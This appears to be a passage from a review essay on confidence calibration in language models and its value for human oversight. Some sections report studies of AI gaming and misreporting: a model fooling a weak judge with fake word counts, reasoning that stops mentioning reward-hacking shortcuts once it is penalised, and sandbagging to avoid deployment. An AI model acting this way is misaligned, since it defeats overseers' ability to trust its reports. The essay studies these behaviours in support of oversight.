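| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% |
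| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% |

GRPO achieved about two thirds of ESMA's gain but needed more than four times the computing time. On the 3B model, it raised d′type2 from 0.29 to 0.87 while accuracy stayed at about 35%, which shows that most of ESMA's gain on that model is possible without better answers. When Park and colleagues taught the model invented facts and then applied PPO or GRPO, it forgot nearly all of them, which did not happen with ESMA.

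None of these experiments trains a second model on the same record of right and wrong answers, a control that would separate self-knowledge from question difficulty. If the second model could learn to predict Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors just as well, ESMA would not necessarily have taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to use information that only it has.

### Whether another model can make the same predictions

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built such a control for a different kind of self-knowledge. They trained models to predict features of their own replies to a prompt, such as the second letter or whether a number would be odd or even. Each model had to make its prediction without writing any reasoning first. They then trained a different model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models relied only on the examples, they should have predicted that behaviour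 about equally well.

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Both models had this advantage, so it can't come from one being more capable. More training examples didn't close the gap.

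In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict itself. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model had apparently not just memorised a description of itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that it works out internally what it would reply and then identifies the feature it was asked about, which would explain why it failed on long replies such as film reviews.

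A model does not always predict its own behavior better than another model does. When the task was to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no self-prediction advantage when it trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their replies. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model could, without introspecting, predict itself better than another model does if the two differ in training data or in what they learn easily.

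Binder and colleagues point out that predicting a reply is also different from predicting whether it is right. A model can in principle work out its own reply, but whether the reply is true depends on facts outside the model. A model might therefore have private access to how consistent its answers are but not to which of its consistent answers are wrong, which is roughly what the self-consistency training experiments found.

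Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 20,000 graded answers to estimate the chance that an answer was right. To find out how much of this skill came from the question alone, they trained other copies with the original grades but replaced every answer with a wrong one. These copies could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. They did about as well as a probe of the unchanged model's activations, but significantly worse than copies trained on the real answers. This suggests that the learned confidence depends a good deal on the question's difficulty, but also on the particular answer.

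However, a model that knows the subject can judge an answer without self-knowledge. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC when judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B had when judging its own.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict their own and each other's errors on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. To separate the two skills, they sometimes hid the answer being judged. A model that sees only the question can't compare that answer with the right one, so knowing the right one doesn't help it much.

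| Predicting model | Whose errors | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | its own | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | its own | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen, which was more accurate than Llama on MMLU, also judged errors better in every comparison. If models had private information about their own errors, Qwen's lead should have been larger on its own errors than on Llama's. When the models were given only the question, it was larger on its own errors (0.031 against 0.006), but with about 3,500 test questions, a difference that small could be chance. When they were also given the answer, Qwen's lead was larger on Llama's errors.

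Training might have hidden an advantage the models had before, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and its AUROC was higher for Mistral 7B's answers (0.844) than for its own (0.794).

They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy trained on Qwen3-8B's record alone, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. Part of this gain may come from having eight times as many examples. But the other models' mistakes could help only because models tend to fail on similar questions or because the copy had become better at marking answers, and neither requires introspection.

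### Questions on which models disagree

Shared difficulty also complicates these comparisons. If two models get the same questions right most of the time, a signal of one model's uncertainty will also predict the other's errors, and information private to the first model will look as if it were available to others. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

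One study trained probes to predict a model's errors from activations recorded while a model read the question. Some probes used the activations of the model being judged, and others used another model's. Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The study then compared the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here the model's own activations did better by about 5% in every comparison on factual questions, but had no advantage on mathematics.

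The 5% is probably an overestimate, because the other model's success is misleading by construction on these questions, and a probe that had learned to rely on it would do worse than one without that information. Still, the advantage appeared for all three models, which is hard to explain if their activations reflected only general difficulty. The contrast between subjects also makes sense, because models differ in which facts they have stored. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage grew in the later layers, as expected if it comes from retrieving facts.

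Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for self-knowledge using models' choices, without training them or asking how confident they were. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's earlier results on the same questions, controlling for topic, length, human difficulty ratings and, for some models, the model's own guess of how many educated people would know the answer.

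Many of the 17 models still delegated more often on questions they had previously got wrong, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Delegation also correlated with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the options, at nearly 0.5 in the best case. This suggests that some models can use a signal of their own uncertainty, although that signal is only a moderate guide to whether they are right.

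Cues to difficulty often influenced delegation as much as the model's own record did, and models misread them. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what either the model or its teammate would have scored alone, by 5 to 9 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

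Ackerman's controls cover only the features he measured, so some of the remaining correlation could come from subtler signs of difficulty. His other experiment is less open to this objection. He told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. A model that can't tell what it would have answered can avoid that answer only by guessing. Several models changed their answers more often than when he told them only that the answer had been lost, though at best about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, none of the alternative strategies he tested could explain the result. As in Binder and colleagues' study, the result concerns a model's knowledge of what it would answer, not of whether that answer is right.

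### Errors that show in the activations

Several recent studies have found that a model's activations contain information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a simple probe detected wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, while the models' stated confidence was uninformative. The probe's AUROC was already 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text. In about 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe gave a high error score.

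*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a probe of a model's last layer on questions where the model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, the probe picked the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Hidden Error Awareness* reports that copying activations from correct solutions into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero, and concludes that the signal accompanies errors but doesn't control them. A high AUROC also doesn't rule out that the probe is reading the question's difficulty, since one model's activations can predict another's errors. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which a model's activations were indistinguishable whether it retrieved a false fact or a true one, which would limit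 what any training could bring out.

Much of the information that seems hidden in a model's activations can be recovered from its output probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with the margin between the scores a model gives to its possible verdicts, which can be calculated from those probabilities. Using the margin closed most of the gap between the probes and the stated verdicts. The stated verdicts did worse mainly because of a misplaced threshold, which made the model lean towards one verdict whatever the evidence, and correcting it required no access to the activations. The probes added a further 0.008 to 0.076 of AUROC.

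*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports similar gains. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to all the information available from the output raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were below 0.005 on a task where the output already gave nearly perfect detection. The ESMA figures also suggest a misplaced threshold, because the untrained 1.5B model had an AUROC of 0.67 even though its yes/no replies were almost worthless.

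### Which kind of improvement the training produced

Training can change a model's confidence level, improve how it reports information it already has, or give it new information about its errors. Park and colleagues found a clear example of the first when they applied Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning to the Qwen2.5 models. In the 1.5B model, ECE fell from 0.80 to 0.08, while AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.70. In the 3B and 7B models, calibration also improved greatly, while AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.04.

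ESMA's results fit the view that training helps a model report knowledge it already has. In the 1.5B model, part of the change came from a better-placed threshold, and the rise in AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75 is real but modest. Park and colleagues didn't compare the trained model with a probe or with self-consistency in the untrained model, so there is no sign that training added to what the model already contained. Binder and colleagues' results also fit better reporting, since their models predicted their own behavior poorly before training, and afterward predicted it better than another model trained on the same examples.

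The best evidence that training adds new information comes from Kapoor and colleagues. On questions without answer options, a probe of the unchanged model did clearly worse than fine-tuning that could alter the model's internal processing. But the probe read only the last layer, and a better one might have found more. Even if the information was new, much of it was about which questions tend to be answered incorrectly and how to grade an answer. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that another model could learn both equally well.

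Ackerman's and Ashuach's studies involved no confidence training, so they can't show what training does. They indicate that models have a little private information about their errors on factual questions. Training could make the models' stated confidence reflect this information. To find out whether it does, researchers could train one model with ESMA, train a second model on the first one's record of right and wrong answers, and compare their predictions on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. None of these studies included that experiment.

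## What trained confidence is worth to an overseer

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200 answers. If the model states 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer can do no better than pick answers at random. That finds about 40 errors and misses about 160.

Now suppose training teaches the model to mark 300 answers as low-confidence, and 120 of the errors are among them. Its AUROC is then about 0.69, the same as Qwen2.5-7B reached on HotpotQA after training with the RLCR reward. The reviewer checks 200 of the 300 and finds about 80 errors, twice as many for the same work. Of the roughly 120 errors left, about 40 are in low-confidence answers the reviewer had no time to check, and 80 are among the 700 high-confidence answers. Those 80 take more checking to find, because only one in nine high-confidence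 answers is wrong, compared with two in five low-confidence answers.

The reviewer would check the same answers and find the same errors whether the two labels were 60% and 89%, which would be well calibrated, or 97% and 99%, which would be badly overconfident.

### Where the confidence level matters

A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of answers just needs them ranked by confidence, but many systems use a fixed threshold. Suppose a company accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 80% and sends the rest to a person. If the model's labels are 60% and 89%, the 300 answers labeled 60% go to review. If the labels are 97% and 99%, the company accepts every answer, including all 200 errors.

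The confidence level also matters when a system chooses between models' answers. Suppose one model always states 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always states 80% and is right 80% of the time. A system that takes the more confident answer will always choose the less accurate model.

It matters again when the overseer weighs the cost of a check against the cost of an error. Suppose a check costs $10 and always catches an error, and a missed error costs $50. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 20%. The possible policies cost:

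| Policy | Checks | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Check everything | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Check the 300 low-confidence answers | $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |

A model that states 80% for every answer is no help in this case, because checking every answer costs the same as checking none. Discrimination saves $3,000, but only if the confidence level is about right. If the labels were 97% and 99%, an overseer following the rule would check nothing and lose the saving.

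*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces rules of this kind to work by Chow in 1970 and notes that later versions also account for the human expert's error rate. That error rate can change the decision. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, checking a low-confidence answer saves 0.4 × 0.5 × $50 = $10 on average, which is what the check costs.

### New kinds of task

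An overseer can correct the confidence level with a lookup table, but the table's accuracy depends on how closely the new work resembles the old. In the self-consistency training experiments, discrimination only partly carried over to new subjects, and calibration error nearly doubled on one of them. Suppose the overseer moves the model to harder questions, where 30% of its high-confidence answers are wrong. At the costs above, every answer is worth checking, but the old table still shows 89%, so an overseer who follows the rule would skip them.

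Further training can make the calibration table inaccurate even if the questions stay the same. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks can change a model's reasoning, tool use and activations, all of which confidence estimators rely on. According to the paper, how well the estimators work after such changes is an open question. Calibration results for one version of a model therefore may not hold for the next.

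An overseer can test the model again on the new work. Checking the confidence level takes few marked answers, since 100 give the model's accuracy to within about 8 points. Checking discrimination takes many more. If 20 of the 100 answers are wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.69 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way. Reducing that margin to 0.04 takes about 1,000 marked answers, 200 of them wrong. An overseer who tests on a small sample will therefore notice that the model's confidence is too high or too low long before noticing that it no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones.

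### Long tasks with a single confidence number

Developers increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to estimate whether a coding agent built on the same model would succeed. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. The models gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch. They could read the code but not run it.

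| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate for finished patch | AUROC, before starting | AUROC, finished patch | AUROC, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates for finished patches barely distinguished successes from failures. Estimates made before there was a patch seem to have been slightly better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the model more confident and less responsive to the task's difficulty. With only 100 tasks, these differences are well within the margin of error, though they go the same way in all three models.

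Estimates during the work show why an overseer shouldn't rely on calibration error. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%. ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, because confidence fell more on the tasks that succeeded (by 46 points) than on those that failed (by 38). (Gemini's AUROC rose over the same stretch, from 0.49 to 0.64, so this isn't a general rule.)

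Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered their confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about as much on bad patches as on good ones (12 points against 11), so the instruction simply lowered its confidence overall. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, adjusted the level far better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. But an ECE of 0.01 with an AUROC of 0.58 is close to the result for the model that gives an estimate of 80% every time.

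The bug hunt may have added real information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model (p = .18 and p = .09), so a larger test is needed.

Asking several models for a second opinion wouldn't have helped much either. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

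Part of the difficulty is that one number has to cover many steps. It is tempting to ask for confidence at each step and multiply, but Lin, Lan and colleagues show with a simple example that this can fail even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Imagine a task with two steps, each of which works half the time, so that 50% is the right confidence for both. If the same coin toss decides both steps, so that heads makes both work, the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between them, the chance that both work is

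P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The range widens quickly with more steps. If an agent must complete 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, its chance of overall success is 36% when the steps are independent, but could be anywhere from 0% to 95% depending on how they are related. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying their accuracies underestimated the agent's reliability. Multiplying also doesn't work for agents that can notice a failed step and retry it, because they can still complete the task after a failure.

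It is better to ask the model directly for the chance that the whole task will succeed and to score its estimate against the result. But when Lin, Lan and colleagues did this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of the work also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

Timing is also a problem, because *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence predicted failure poorly until shortly before the end of a task. Halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.46. At the end, average confidence was 65% and ECE was 0.34. Both ECE figures equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the whole improvement in ECE came from lower average confidence. The paper's separate tests of failure detection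 did improve sharply towards the end, but a warning at that point comes too late to save the work or prevent earlier mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more encouraging about discrimination. It also found agents overconfident, but concluded that their confidence was useful for ranking, though not as a probability. How well an agent can judge its own progress probably depends on the task, especially on whether the environment shows it the results of its actions.

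None of these agents had special training in confidence, so training could improve on their results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents with a proper scoring rule that compares the confidence at each step with the final outcome, and reported that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of that outcome in several environments. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that search tools made agents severely overconfident, which it attributed to noise in what they retrieve, and proposed a reinforcement learning method to correct this. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) did not change the agent but trained a small separate model on features of the whole run. This improved both calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks, so an overseer doesn't have to get the confidence estimate from the agent itself.

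An overseer may need more than an accurate forecast of failure to decide when to step in. Interrupting an agent with a 20% chance of success wastes the overseer's time if nobody can raise that chance. It is more useful to interrupt an agent with a 60% chance if one answer from the user would raise it to 95%. Lin, Lan and colleagues call the gain from acting now the intervention advantage, and note that there is no standard way yet to estimate it.

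### Graders who miss errors

All training methods that use right-or-wrong labels assume the labels are correct. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but on harder work the labels come from people or models that miss errors. The quadratic rule then rewards the model for stating the chance that the grader will approve.

When graders miss some of a model's errors, the harm to its trained confidence depends on which errors they miss. If they miss a random third, a model with a chance p of being right scores best by stating p + (1 − p)/3. It would state 73% when its real chance is 60%, and 93% when its real chance is 90%. Its answers stay in the same order of confidence, so the only harm is that the stated confidence is too high.

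But graders are more likely to miss errors that look convincing. Suppose they catch 120 of the 200 errors in the example and approve the other 80 every time, and the model learns to predict their verdicts perfectly. It then gives 0% confidence to the 120 caught errors and 100% to every other answer, including the 80 missed errors. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 1 on the graders' labels, but its true AUROC is 0.80. More training with the same graders would only reinforce this, since the model would lose 0.49 points for stating 30% on one of the missed errors.

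The closest experimental evidence is about models reporting instructions they broke. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could write a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

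*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge therefore became less accurate about the answers during training, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

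Barak and colleagues argue that this happens because admitting the trick is the easier way to earn the reward. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Getting the judge to accept it should be easy, because the model can point to the sentence and the judge has only one thing to verify.

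This is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over well to confidence in answers. When a wrong answer is an honest error, the model has no trick to disclose, and a grader that also accepts the answer will see low confidence as a mistake. The argument is also weaker for subtle violations, because a judge that can't spot one may give full marks to a confession that lists only a few minor faults, and may not follow the model's explanation of the violation if it gives one.

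### When an honest report lowers the reward

A proper scoring rule gives a model the most reward for stating its confidence honestly only if nothing else depends on what it states. Under the quadratic rule, stating c when the true chance is p lowers the expected score by (c − p)², so a small exaggeration loses very little. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses only 0.04 points on average by stating 80%. Suppose answers with stated confidence below 80% go to a reviewer, who finds faults in some of them. If review lowers the model's reward by more than 0.04 points on average, training will favour stating 80%.

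This kind of pressure can change what a model writes, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to satisfy the grader without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, shortcut-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

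The 61% is a count of words, not of the shortcuts the model mentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the model was getting worse.

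This run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Training can also discourage low confidence numbers, so the same thing could happen to them if developers penalise a model for sounding unsure.

OpenAI's confession method tries to avoid this by separating the two rewards. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4% on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. The model therefore failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, so the true figure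 is probably closer to 9%.

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was clearly more likely to call the behaviour a failure instead of saying that it wasn't sure. Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid scoring too well to be deployed. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what the developers ask about and still leave out something they didn't think to ask about.

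### Admitting misconduct and estimating error

Confessing to a broken instruction is different from reporting confidence in a fact. A model that wrote "(12)" after a 15-word sentence can check this against the text and its instructions. It can't check the date of a battle this way, because the date depends on facts outside the conversation, and even a perfectly honest model can be wrong about those. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore work worst on the errors for which an overseer most needs a confidence estimate.

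Suppose 20 of the 200 errors in the example came from shortcuts the model took knowingly. Perfect confessions would reveal only those 20, while perfect confidence estimates would flag all 200 without showing which ones involved cheating. Those 20 may matter most, because a model that cheats on one task may cheat on others.

Models may still learn to admit factual mistakes and to admit hidden objectives in overlapping ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also made it more willing to admit hidden objectives. The training seems to have made the model more candid about things it can already detect, which would help it report information it has but wouldn't give it any more.

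The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, which developers switch off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't change the answers, whereas confession training could in principle, because it changes the same weights that produce them. Separate weights would also be a convenient way to study confidence training without any change in accuracy.

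### What people do with stated confidence

A good confidence signal is of little use if the reviewer misreads it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants didn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

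With the models' ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o on trivia, so most of the useful information did not reach the participants. The participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were least confident in an answer after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

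Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of always matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. Both calibration and discrimination improved. So training that makes a model's wording reflect its internal confidence should help readers, even if it adds no knowledge.

Participants were better at judging the model's answers when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them had no expertise in subjects such as college physics. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they changed its answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can do something about it, such as look it up, ask an expert or leave the question open, and the study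 didn't allow participants to do any of these.

The models in this study are old, and participants saw words rather than numbers, so the exact figures may not apply to a reviewer today. The result about decisions is less likely to be outdated, because it depends on what the reviewer knows, not on the model.

### Checks an overseer should ask for

An overseer should ask for both AUROC and ECE, measured on tasks that resemble the intended work but were not used in the training. For agents, the overseer should ask for separate figures for early and late stages.

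AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so it also helps to count the errors the signal finds among the answers a reviewer has time to check. Suppose another model marks only 75 of the 1,000 answers as low-confidence, but all 75 are wrong. Its AUROC is also 0.69. A reviewer with time for 200 checks would find about 92 errors with this model, compared with 80 in the original example. With time for 300 checks, the reviewer would find 105 instead of 120, so which model is better depends on how many answers the reviewer can check.

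The developer should also show that accuracy did not change. Otherwise, a higher AUROC may come from better answers, or from a model that no longer attempts most of the questions.

Next, the overseer should ask for a baseline in which a separate model predicts the errors from the questions alone. If that model predicts them as well as the answering model's confidence does, the overseer could use its estimates instead, and they wouldn't depend on the answering model's incentives. For agents, confidence should also predict errors better than the number of steps taken so far.

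Finally, someone has to audit the high-confidence answers, including the errors a model repeats every time, because a reviewer who follows the confidence ranking may never look at them. In the example, moving 50 of the 200 checks to a random sample of high-confidence answers would reduce the errors found from about 80 to about 66, but the reviewer would find about six errors among the high-confidence answers and could estimate how many more there are. If the sample contained no errors, that would rule out an error rate above about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 answers without an error. The auditors also need more time or better tools than the graders who supplied the training labels, or they will approve the same wrong answers.
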